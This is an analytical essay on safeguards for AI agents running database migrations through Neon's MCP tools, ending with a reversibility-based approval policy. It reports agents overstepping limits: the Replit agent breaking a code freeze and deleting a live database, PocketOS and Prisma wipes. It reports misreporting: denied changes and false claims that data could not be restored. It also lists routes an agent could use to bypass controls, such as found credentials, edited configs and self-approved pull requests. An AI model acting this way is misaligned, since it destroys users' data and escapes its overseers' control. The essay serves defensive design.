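*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work. Ten migration approvals recorded by a client are therefore weak evidence that the user would approve the eleventh.

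### Whether users notice a dangerous request

Measuring how carefully people review commands requires planting one they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

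Anthropic published this study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. A shop owner with a million customers has more to lose and might read more carefully. On the other hand, the planted command was obviously dangerous, while `ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN recovery_email` looks like routine maintenance. It's hard to say which difference matters more. The decline over a session probably applies here too, because the prompt for the complete call may come after dozens of prompts for harmless queries.

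Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, and 12 of them approved deleting the timesheet.

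A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, setting a client to "ask before destructive tools" doesn't guarantee that the user will refuse any of them.

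Yan's participants resemble the non-developers Neon hopes to serve, and they did much better than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Their task was also easier in one respect than catching a faulty migration, because they had to notice an action nobody had requested. A user with a faulty migration has usually requested the change and must notice that the agent got it wrong.

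Reports of real damage point to the same two problems: users get too many prompts, and the prompts contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one. A prompt that shows only a migration ID also gives the user too little information, and so, to some extent, does one that shows SQL without the number of rows it will delete.

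Asking for approval more often can reduce safety if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that the safest policy is to send the reviewer fewer actions than the maximum. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment with people, but Anthropic's testers behaved much as the model assumes. To help users review the complete call carefully, a client should avoid asking them to approve queries that only read data.

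### How reviewers change over time

Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar effect in code review. They followed 400 developers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The developers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the developers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

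The agents may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of their code with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation because the developers who became most likely to approve code also cut their comments the most, but better code could produce that pattern too.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. Similarly, a four-hour gap between a migration's prepare and complete calls doesn't show that anyone spent even a few minutes reading the SQL.

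Code review is the most like reading a migration of all these settings. Even at the end of the study, the developers approved fewer than half of the changes, though many of their other reviews were comments without a verdict. A code reviewer sees every changed line and is there to find faults, while someone answering a permission prompt is usually in the middle of other work.

### Agents that check their own work

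An agent that makes the complete call "If satisfied" must first judge a migration it wrote in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects a model's judgement by asking ten models to rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. In one version, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user, while in others it appeared as something the model had just produced.

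Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, models rated software patches, and the experimenters ran each patch to see whether it worked. When a model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a working patch higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. This rate fell to 89% when the model rated a patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code when the patch appeared to be their own.

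Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference by itself. The position of the patch in the conversation mattered much more, and letting the model reason more didn't reliably help. These results suggest an easy improvement for migrations, in which a client could open a new conversation and give the SQL, the user's request and the row counts to a model that hasn't seen the earlier work. Khullar and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on code and computer tasks, so the size of the effect for current models and SQL is unknown.

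Claude Code's auto mode separates the reviewer from the agent more fully. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because they may contain malicious instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that had exceeded their authority.

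The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls at Anthropic, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a code repository. An agent could similarly mistake "tidy up the users table" for permission to drop `recovery_email`.

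With Neon's current pair of tools, this reviewer would see the SQL in the call that completes the migration. Tool results are hidden from it, so it wouldn't see the query result showing that 400,000 customers have entered a recovery address, unless the user had mentioned the number. It might therefore stop an agent that drops a column without being asked, but it has less information to judge by when the user asked to drop the column without knowing what was in it.

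### Agents that don't stop to ask

Some agents fail to ask even when the request looks like a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one task, the instruction begins with archiving a single file and ends with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. The agent deleted everything and reported success without asking or warning the user. Unlike an agent that ignores an order to wait, it followed its instruction, but a user who had worded a migration badly would get the same result.

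An agent can also learn from a user not to ask for confirmation. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studies agents that keep notes between sessions. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete a migration file from a development machine. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies, "You don't need to run it by me, just do it." The agent then writes itself a note that the user prefers action without approval "even for irreversible actions", although the user was talking about one file created that morning.

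*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) covers the setting closest to Neon's. It tested agents on tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems, including PostgreSQL. One task was to tidy up a production database by removing everything except five named tables. A backup copy of the orders was not among the five, and agents deleted it. After doing damage, agents failed to give a usable report at least a fifth of the time, usually because they had reached their turn limit. At least 4% of the reports they did write omitted or denied the change. The models were small and ran on local hardware, so the models people use with Neon probably do better. But a user who decides based on the agent's report has no protection if that report is wrong.

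### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent ignoring an instruction to wait involved Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app and had declared a "code and action freeze". The agent made changes anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

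Lemkin's project had an instruction file telling the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent later wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what happened. If the database was already empty, something else had emptied it. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that he tried to impose another freeze a few days later and the agent broke it within seconds.

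A two-step tool would have covered the command the agent named. Such commands change a database's structure to match the code and may delete data that no longer fits. On a temporary branch, the deletion would have affected only a copy, and a row count would have revealed it.

But the agent would have had to use the tool. Lemkin's freeze and his instruction file were text for the model to read, as is Neon's instruction to ask for confirmation. An agent that ignores the first two could ignore the third, or skip the prepare call by running `db:push` from the command line. Replit had also been using one database for previews, testing and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate development and production databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent.

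### Later deletions of production data

In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy` with an outdated record of the infrastructure. The command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots, according to Kaya and colleagues, and the data was restored a day later from a copy held by Amazon's support staff. A migration tool wouldn't have applied, because the agent was removing servers rather than changing a schema.

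The same is true of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, met a credential problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written on behalf of the hosting company, Railway, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent the deletion straight to Railway's API. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the agent as writing afterwards that it "should have asked you first". Railway recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

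A case from July 2026 is much closer to Neon's pair of tools, because the agent was working on a migration. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database while repairing a personal project's schema. The agent ran a Prisma command that needs a "shadow database", a disposable one where Prisma replays earlier migrations. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

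Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that this version of Prisma wipes the shadow database without asking at the start of every run. Neon's prepare call would probably have prevented the accident because the server creates the temporary branch itself, so the agent cannot name production as the disposable copy. The complete call is less safe in this respect because the agent tells the server which branch to delete.

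Madden, who works for Prisma, also describes an agent that dropped 87 tables when asked to add one field. The project's settings pointed at production, and when Prisma's older tools refused to continue, their error messages named the option that overrides the refusal. With a two-step tool, the tables would have disappeared only from the copy, but the agent would have had to notice they were missing, which a query for the new field wouldn't show.

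In an undated *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity says the tool wiped a live database while trying to reset an administrator's password. The only explanation came from the agent. Resetting a password isn't a schema migration, so an agent would have had no reason to use the two-step migration tools.

In three of these six cases, including Replit, the agent was changing a schema or preparing to, and a temporary branch could have contained the damage. All three agents used some other command, and nothing suggests they would have chosen a safer tool if one had been available. Six well-known cases can't show how common each type is, and larger collections have the same limitation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of 547 incidents with coding agents, but neither counts the sessions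 in which nothing went wrong.

### A formula for the remaining harm

A simple model separates the contribution of the test from that of the review:

```text
harm reaching the main branch = p(1 - t)(1 - r)
```

Here *p* is the share of migrations that would do lasting harm if the agent ran them directly on the main branch. The test stops a share *t* of these, either because the SQL fails or because the agent notices a problem on the temporary branch and abandons the migration. Whoever decides on the call that completes the migration then stops a share *r* of the rest.

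Suppose an agent writes 10,000 migrations and 5% are harmful, which makes 500. If the test stops 40% of them, 300 are left for the review. All the numbers here, including the values of *r*, are invented:

| Who decides on the complete call | r | Stopped by the review | Harmful migrations applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive reviewer | 70% | 210 | 90 |
| A habitual approver | 10% | 30 | 270 |
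| The agent itself | 5% | 15 | 285 |

On these numbers, a habitual approver is barely better than having no human reviewer. A team with such an approver could truthfully say that a person authorises every migration, but there would be three times as much harm to its main branch as to that of a team with an attentive reviewer.

A team must measure *r* only on harmful migrations that passed the test. Suppose the team instead gives a reviewer all 500 harmful migrations without testing them first, and the reviewer refuses 290, or 58%. These include all 200 that the test would have stopped, because a reviewer and a test both tend to catch the obvious errors. Of the 300 that would have passed, the reviewer refused only 90, so the correct *r* is 30%. With 58% in the formula, the team would expect 126 harmful migrations to reach the main branch, when 210 actually would.

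The reviewer should also see the test result during the measurement, as they would in normal use. A message such as "I've verified that the column has been dropped" may make people review less carefully than they would if they saw only the SQL. If so, adding a test lowers *r*, which cancels part of the test's benefit.

None of the studies above measured *r* in this sense. Anthropic's 13.6% is for obviously dangerous commands that had not passed a test, and Yan's 59.6% is for actions that nobody had requested. To estimate its own *r*, a team could occasionally use a disposable project to submit a migration that runs without errors but destroys something, such as the one that drops `recovery_email`, and record whether the reviewer refuses it.

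### What self-approval still achieves

The two steps can be useful even if the agent always approves its own work, because the temporary branch gives it facts that it didn't have when it wrote the SQL. If the number of users on the branch drops from 1,000,000 to 999,963, the agent can act on that without being a good judge of its own work. Self-review also has some value. The 89% in Khullar and colleagues' test is lower than 99%, but higher than the 50% that guessing would give.

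If an agent runs only the query that Neon suggests, *t* may be close to zero, and by the formula self-approval then lets through about 475 of the 500 and a habitual approver about 450. If the agent also compares row counts and totals, and *t* rises to 40%, self-approval lets through 285. Better checks by the agent would then help far more than a person who clicks "yes" out of habit. An attentive reviewer would still do best, letting through only 150 even with the weak test.

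The gap between the prepare and complete calls also gives a user who is watching a chance to interrupt, as experienced Claude Code users often do. That chance may be brief, because an agent can make the second call seconds after the first, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The two calls also leave a record, which makes repairs faster but doesn't prevent the damage. If the recovery page breaks on Monday, a developer can look up which SQL ran on Friday and restore the column from Neon's history, provided that history hasn't expired. A single `run_sql` call would leave its SQL in the same logs, so using two calls mainly adds a link between what the agent tested and what it applied.

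Self-approval is therefore reasonable for adding a new, empty column, or for changes to a development database that the team can recreate. It is much harder to justify when a migration deletes or overwrites production data, because a successful test is least informative for those changes. Anthropic found that its automatic reviewer caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

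## Taking the second step out of the agent's hands

If an agent can approve its own migration, someone else needs to make that decision. This only helps if the agent has no other way to change the main branch, and Neon's server provides several.

### Other ways to change the main branch

The most obvious tool that can alter the main branch is `run_sql`, which Neon feared a model would pick by mistake. `run_sql_transaction`, which runs several statements together, can alter the branch in the same way. So can `explain_sql_statement` if the agent asks it to measure real running times, because PostgreSQL then has to execute the statement. Since October 2026, Neon has turned this measurement off by default, and warns that any changes the statement makes will persist.

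Some tools change the main branch without any SQL from the agent. For example, `restore_snapshot` restores a saved copy of a branch. If an agent left out the target branch, the tool used to overwrite the branch the snapshot came from, which could be production. Neon fixed this in November 2026. Restores now wait for a second step by default, so somebody can check the restored branch first.

An agent can also bypass the server with a connection string, a line of text containing the database's address, a user name and usually a password. If the agent has a command line, it can pass the string to any PostgreSQL program and run any SQL that user has permission to run. The server's `get_connection_string` tool returns one on request. Since 20 November 2026, the results of other tools have also included connection strings and passwords by default, so that agents can finish setting up an application.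 Adding `secrets=none` to the server's address turns this off.

A coding agent may find a login without going through Neon's server. The command `neon env pull` writes the database's connection string to a file in the project, and `neon mcp`, which installs the server, by default writes a Neon API key to the client's configuration. An agent that can read those files can use both. The agent in the PocketOS deletion found its access token on the user's machine in much the same way. The installer's `--oauth` option makes the user sign in through a browser and leaves no API key in the configuration.

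Neon's broadest and newest tool is `call_api`, which can call any route in Neon's API. Neon added it on 27 November 2026, along with `search_api`, which helps the agent find the right route. Neon's example is changing a project setting, but the same API can also remove the protection from a protected branch.

Neon announced no limits on `call_api`, and its main guide to the server is three weeks older than the announcement. Read-only mode may well exclude the tool or restrict it to reading, but a team should check. According to Neon, the server's `/api/list-tools` address lists the tools active under any combination of settings and requires no login. The list can show whether `call_api` is available, but probably not which routes it accepts.

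### What read-only mode blocks

Read-only mode turns off both migration tools. The prepare call creates a branch, which counts as a write, so an agent in this mode can't test a migration. The mode suits an agent that answers questions about the data.

Neon has given conflicting accounts of whether the mode also blocks SQL writes. In the November 2025 changelog entry that announced the mode, *Data masking (Beta)* (2025), Neon said that queries would run in read-only transactions, in which PostgreSQL rejects changes to tables. It recommended using the mode with production databases "without any risk of accidental modifications". In January, Neon (2026) described the same protection in its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor.

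Neon's early 2026 README for the server contradicts both. It says read-only mode limited which tools an agent could use but not what SQL it could run, so `run_sql` could still insert, update or delete rows. The mode also left `get_connection_string` available, so an agent with a command line could have connected directly to the database and bypassed any restrictions the server placed on queries.

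The README may have been out of date, but the protection had at least one gap. In October 2026, Neon removed `run_sql_transaction` from read-only mode because an agent could use it to write data. Neon didn't explain how, but one likely way is to send `COMMIT` as the first statement, which ends the read-only transaction and lets the remaining statements run normally. This shouldn't work with `run_sql`, which accepts only a single query.

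By November 2026, `get_connection_string` was also unavailable in read-only mode, and Neon's guide no longer contained the warning about `run_sql`. The guide recommends `run_sql` for read queries but doesn't explain what stops an `UPDATE`. A team can find out by trying to create a table through a read-only connection to a disposable project.

Supabase, another company that hosts PostgreSQL, recommends read-only mode by default for its MCP server. In this mode, the server runs the agent's queries as a PostgreSQL user without write permission and turns off the tool for applying migrations. PostgreSQL itself then rejects a write, even if the server's code fails to recognise it.

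### Roles, projects and protected branches

Neon's users can get similar protection by choosing a PostgreSQL role, which is a database user with its own permissions. Neon's SQL tools normally log in as the database's owner. Since October 2026, users can add `roleName=app_reader` to the server's address to make every SQL tool log in as `app_reader` instead. The server then rejects requests for a different role and turns off `get_connection_string`. Users must create the role carefully, because roles made in Neon's console can read all data.

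PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner, or a role with the owner's rights, alter the table. A migration run as `app_reader` would therefore fail on the main branch. It would also fail on the temporary branch, because Neon copies the roles along with the data. Changing the role's permissions therefore can't let an agent test a migration while preventing it from applying one.

Choosing a role also limits only the SQL an agent can run. The agent may still have the `create_postgres_role` tool, which creates an administrator unless the agent requests fewer privileges, and returns the new password by default. An agent with a command line might then log in as that administrator. Neon advises combining the role with read-only mode and a smaller set of tools, which should prevent this.

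If the server is limited to one project, both migration tools still work fully within that project. The limit protects production only if production is in a different project, but Neon's 2025 default setup puts the production and development branches in the same project.

Tool categories are too coarse to protect the main branch. Neon puts the two migration tools in the `querying` category with `run_sql`, so a team that filters by category must allow or hide all three. Some clients can block a single tool by name, but blocking `run_sql` stops the agent from checking its migration on the temporary branch.

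A coding agent that can edit its client's configuration file could also remove restrictions set in the server's address. If it deleted `readonly=true`, the next connection would have full access. A user who signs in through a browser can choose read-only access there instead, and Neon then also fixes the choice of role at sign-in.

Neon's *Protected branches* lists protections against deleting or resetting a protected branch, and a required backup before restoring it to an earlier state. It lists no protection against SQL, so the complete call can still drop a column. Neon (2025) added a confirmation for queries on protected branches, but it is for people using the SQL editor in the web console. Neon's command-line program also requests confirmation before deploying to a protected branch, but an agent can skip it by adding `-y`.

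Two features of protected branches are more useful here. When someone copies a protected branch, Neon gives the copy's roles new passwords, so a connection string for the temporary branch doesn't work on production. On Neon's Scale plan, a team can also allow connections to protected branches only from listed network addresses, while all other branches accept any address.

The second feature could allow the first call and block the second. Neon's hosted server connects to databases from two fixed addresses. If production is protected and those addresses aren't on its list of allowed addresses, the server should be able to run a migration on a temporary branch but not on production. Neon doesn't describe this use, so a team would have to test it. The agent would also lose `run_sql` on production and would have to take its "before" counts from a second, unchanged copy. It could get around the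 block if it had tools that can edit the list or remove the protection, or if it ran on a laptop whose address is on the list.

### Neon's advice about production

Neon tells users never to connect MCP agents to production databases, and to give the agents only anonymised data. Yet the example migrations in Neon's guides for Zed, Claude Code and Cline are all meant for production.

The guides use a table called `playing_with_neon`, so nobody's data is at risk. But a reader who repeats the steps in a real project goes against Neon's advice with the first call, because it copies production data to the temporary branch by default. Neon's current advice has no exception for read-only mode, although Neon introduced that mode as safe for production.

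A team could follow the advice by giving the agent a separate development project with anonymised data. Neon's data masking feature can create branches where rules replace names, email addresses and phone numbers. Both migration calls then work as usual without changing the production database.

But masking can change the test result. If the rules give every customer a random email address, the shop's 37 duplicates disappear and the unique constraint passes. Someone or something other than the agent then has to repeat the test on a copy of the real data and apply the migration.

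### A confirmation token in the agent's hands

Safe Migrations MCP, a small open-source server, claims to force a confirmation before an agent changes a database. PyPI's *Safe Migrations MCP*, the project's page in the public index of Python packages, describes three calls:

1. `propose_migration_or_edit` stores the SQL and returns an ID with a preview.
2. `simulate_impact` runs the SQL in a transaction, counts the affected rows and undoes everything. It returns a list of risks and a confirmation token.
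3. `apply_change` runs the SQL if the agent sends the ID and the token.

Nothing in the design described on the page prevents an agent from making all three calls in a row and approving its own work. The second call returns the token to the agent, although the page says the agent "physically cannot execute" until somebody passes the token through. In the project's example, the user writes "yes, confirm" and the agent silently copies the token from the earlier result, which it could also do without the user's reply.

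In a second example, the agent asks the user to reply with the exact token before it drops a table. This is better than asking for a "yes", which the user might give carelessly. But the server can't tell who supplied the token, so the agent still chooses whether to ask.

In its answers to common questions on PyPI, the project makes a more modest claim, that the client's approval prompt makes a person read the proposal. That prompt would show `apply_change` with an ID and a token, which tell the user as little as the migration ID in Neon's original design. According to the same page, an agent with another tool for writing files can bypass the server. The same is probably true for databases, because the agent passes the database's address to the server as an argument, and a PostgreSQL address would normally include the password.

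The token is still useful as proof of a test. It works once, expires after 15 minutes and is valid only for the SQL that the server simulated, so the agent can't leave out a `WHERE` clause between the test and the change. Neon's current pair of tools seems to lack this protection. However, Safe Migrations simulates the change on the real database, where a long simulation can block other users of the table.

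The server also labels dangerous SQL, rating a dropped table as critical and a dropped column or an `UPDATE` without `WHERE` as high risk. The statement that deletes the shop's 37 duplicate accounts has a `WHERE` clause, so these rules wouldn't flag it, although the row count would reveal the deletion. For configuration files, the server refuses to apply high-risk changes and leaves them for manual review. The page describes no such refusal for SQL, where the same token authorizes both adding a column and dropping a table.

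The server could make the second step depend on a person by sending them the token through a channel the agent can't read, such as a company chat account. The message would include the SQL and the row count. The server could instead ask the user through elicitation, which would have much the same effect without a token to copy.

### An approver with a separate account

Bytebase, which sells software for managing database changes, moves the decision to apply a change outside the agent's conversation. By its own account, an agent gets an identity in Bytebase but no database connection string. The agent proposes a change, which Bytebase records as an "issue" and checks against more than 200 rules, such as one that flags an `UPDATE` without `WHERE`. The team decides which changes the agent may apply alone and which need a person. In Bytebase's example, a change to a development branch goes through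 automatically, while a change to a production table of financial data goes to a database administrator. Bytebase then applies the change to one environment after another and records both the agent and the person it acted for.

The important difference from Safe Migrations is that only the administrator can approve a change, however persuasively the agent describes it. This safeguard depends on the agent having no other login to the database. If the shop installs Bytebase and leaves the owner's connection string in the project's files, the agent can still run `ALTER TABLE` directly.

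Bytebase argues that rules in a prompt don't work because an agent can reason its way round them. It also criticises sandboxes that control only files and network connections, since they can detect a connection to the database but can't distinguish `SELECT 1` from `DROP SCHEMA`. Both criticisms are fair, although a sandbox that can't reach production doesn't need to read SQL. Bytebase offers no figures on how many harmful changes its rules or approvers stop. It also doesn't say in its post whether editing the SQL after approval cancels the approval, so a buyer should test that before relying on it.

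An administrator may also know less about the data than the person who asked for the change. The rules could flag the shop's `DROP COLUMN recovery_email`, but the administrator would still have to find out that the recovery page uses that column. The approval flow should therefore include someone who works on that page.

### A pull request and a separate pipeline

Software teams already have a way to separate writing a change from applying it. The agent writes the migration as a file and opens a pull request. A person reviews the file and merges it into the main copy of the code. A pipeline, an automated program with its own database login, then runs the migration, so the agent needs no access to production.

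Bytebase reports that Stripe requires human review of every pull request written by an agent, and that an agent platform at Uber produces 11% of the company's merged pull requests. These examples cover code in general, not migrations specifically, but they suggest that large companies can keep requiring human review while using many agents.

Redgate built an MCP server for the first half of this process. According to Redgate's *Flyway MCP Server*, an agent can compare the development database with the project's files, generate migration scripts and test them. The agent can apply changes only to the environments that the project's settings name as development and "shadow", a disposable database for building scripts. The server has no tool for running Flyway's own commands, including the one that applies migrations.

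This boundary holds only if the settings are right. Redgate warns that it fails if either name points to another kind of database, or if the agent edits the settings file with a different tool. The agent that emptied a live database through Prisma in July 2026 made the first mistake when it named production as the shadow database. A login that works only on development databases would protect production even if the settings were wrong. Redgate's server is still a preview, and most of its tools need an Enterprise licence. It generates undo scripts only if the team asks for them.

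The Git host can enforce the review. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes rules that a change must satisfy before anyone can merge it. For example, a team can require approval from another person. Neon's protected branches don't control SQL changes in this way.

The agent needs its own GitHub account, without permission to bypass these rules. If it can use a developer's login, it can approve its own pull request under the developer's name. The team should also cancel an approval when someone pushes a new version, or the agent could replace the SQL after the review. Changes to the pipeline's own files need the same review, because an agent that can edit the pipeline can make it run other SQL or print the production password.

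The agent can still use Neon's prepare call to test the migration on a temporary branch. It then makes the complete call with `applyChanges` set to false, which discards the branch, and puts the SQL in a pull request. The pipeline can then create its own branch from production (Neon provides a GitHub step for this), run the submitted file, and post the row counts and schema diff for the reviewer. The reviewer no longer has to trust the agent's figures, and the test covers the exact file that the pipeline will later run on production.

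| Design | Who holds the production login | What the approver sees | Is approval tied to the exact SQL? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon's pair | Neon's server, which acts on the agent's calls | A chat message, and perhaps the client's prompt | Apparently not to the tested SQL | None if the agent approves its own work |
| Safe Migrations MCP | The server, and probably the agent | The agent's summary, and perhaps a prompt with an ID and a token | The token is, but it doesn't prove approval | None if the agent approves its own work |
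| Bytebase | Bytebase, by its own account | The proposed change, and probably the results of the checks | Bytebase's post doesn't say | None for permitted changes, otherwise until the approver answers |
| Pull request and pipeline | The pipeline | The whole file, and any test results the pipeline adds | Yes, if a new version cancels the approval | Often hours |

Human review can delay a change considerably, as the long waits in Yu and colleagues' study of code review show. An agent building a feature may need to add five columns in an afternoon, and developers who wait until the next day for each one will look for a way around the process. The agent can keep working on a development branch in the meantime, so only the release to production has to wait. But many of the queued changes don't need human review.

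### A policy based on reversibility

A team can shorten the queue by sorting migrations by how easily it could undo them. In an example policy for the shop, the agent submits every migration as a file, and the pipeline tests it on a fresh branch and determines who has to approve it.

| Migration | Can the shop undo it? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column that allows null and has no default | Yes, without loss until something writes to it | Nobody, if the test passes |
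| Create an index without blocking writes | Yes, at any time | Nobody, if the test passes |
| Add a unique constraint or make a column compulsory | Yes, but the website may reject some customers' data until then | A developer |
| Rename a column | Yes, but code that uses the old name fails until then | A developer, who times it with a release |
| Change a column's type or overwrite values | Often only from a copy of the old data | Somebody who knows what the data is for |
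| Drop a column or table, or delete rows | Only from a copy | Somebody who knows what the data is for |
| Anything else | Unknown | A developer, who may pass it on |

The last row matters because the pipeline should approve only the kinds of SQL it recognises. A filter that searches for `DROP` and `DELETE` would miss `SELECT tidy_users();`, even though that function might delete half the table. The pipeline should read the file with a SQL parser and apply it automatically only if every statement is on the permitted list. If a file adds a column and then deletes duplicates, the whole file goes to a person.

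The permitted column can't have a default value, because a change that is easy to undo in the database may have effects elsewhere that aren't. Suppose an agent adds this column:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN is_admin boolean DEFAULT true;
```

If the website already checks `is_admin`, every customer is an administrator until somebody notices, even though dropping the column again takes only a moment. Similarly, the shop can correct the price plan column in the earlier example, but some customers will already have received the wrong invoice.

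Even the simplest migration can interrupt the website. If a long report is reading the table, the migration has to wait for its lock, and everyone behind it waits too. The pipeline can set a time limit of two seconds for the lock and try again later:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE products ADD COLUMN description text;
```

For a dropped column, the shop can split the change in two. The first migration only renames it:

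```sql
ALTER TABLE users RENAME COLUMN recovery_email TO recovery_email_unused;
```

If the recovery page breaks, a developer can restore the old name in seconds, with all 400,000 addresses intact. If nothing breaks for a month, a second migration drops the column. The wait should be long enough for any infrequent job that reads the data, such as a monthly export, to run. Both migrations need approval, but a mistake in the first is easy to correct.

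The policy can also save reviewers time while letting them check dangerous migrations more closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent submits 200 migrations in three months. The pipeline can apply 130 of them alone, 50 need a developer's review, and 20 delete or overwrite data. Reviewing all 200 for five minutes each takes almost 17 hours. Under the policy, the shop can spend five minutes on each of the 50 and 20 minutes on each of the 20, for a total of just under 11 hours. The most dangerous migrations get four times as much review time, and reviewers no longer have to approve 130 harmless ones first.

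People still control the automatic changes, because they write the rule in advance. The rule only limits the agent if the agent can't edit it or choose the category for its own migration. The team should keep the rule in the same repository as the pipeline and require a person to approve every change to it.

Under this policy, the new `description` column reaches production a few minutes after the agent submits it, and the team gets a notification. When the agent submits `DROP COLUMN recovery_email`, the pipeline recognises the statement, counts 400,000 addresses on its own copy of the database, and sends the count and the exact SQL to the developer who maintains the recovery page. That developer has a reason to care whether the column is dropped, and the agent has no login that would let it apply the change without the developer's approval.
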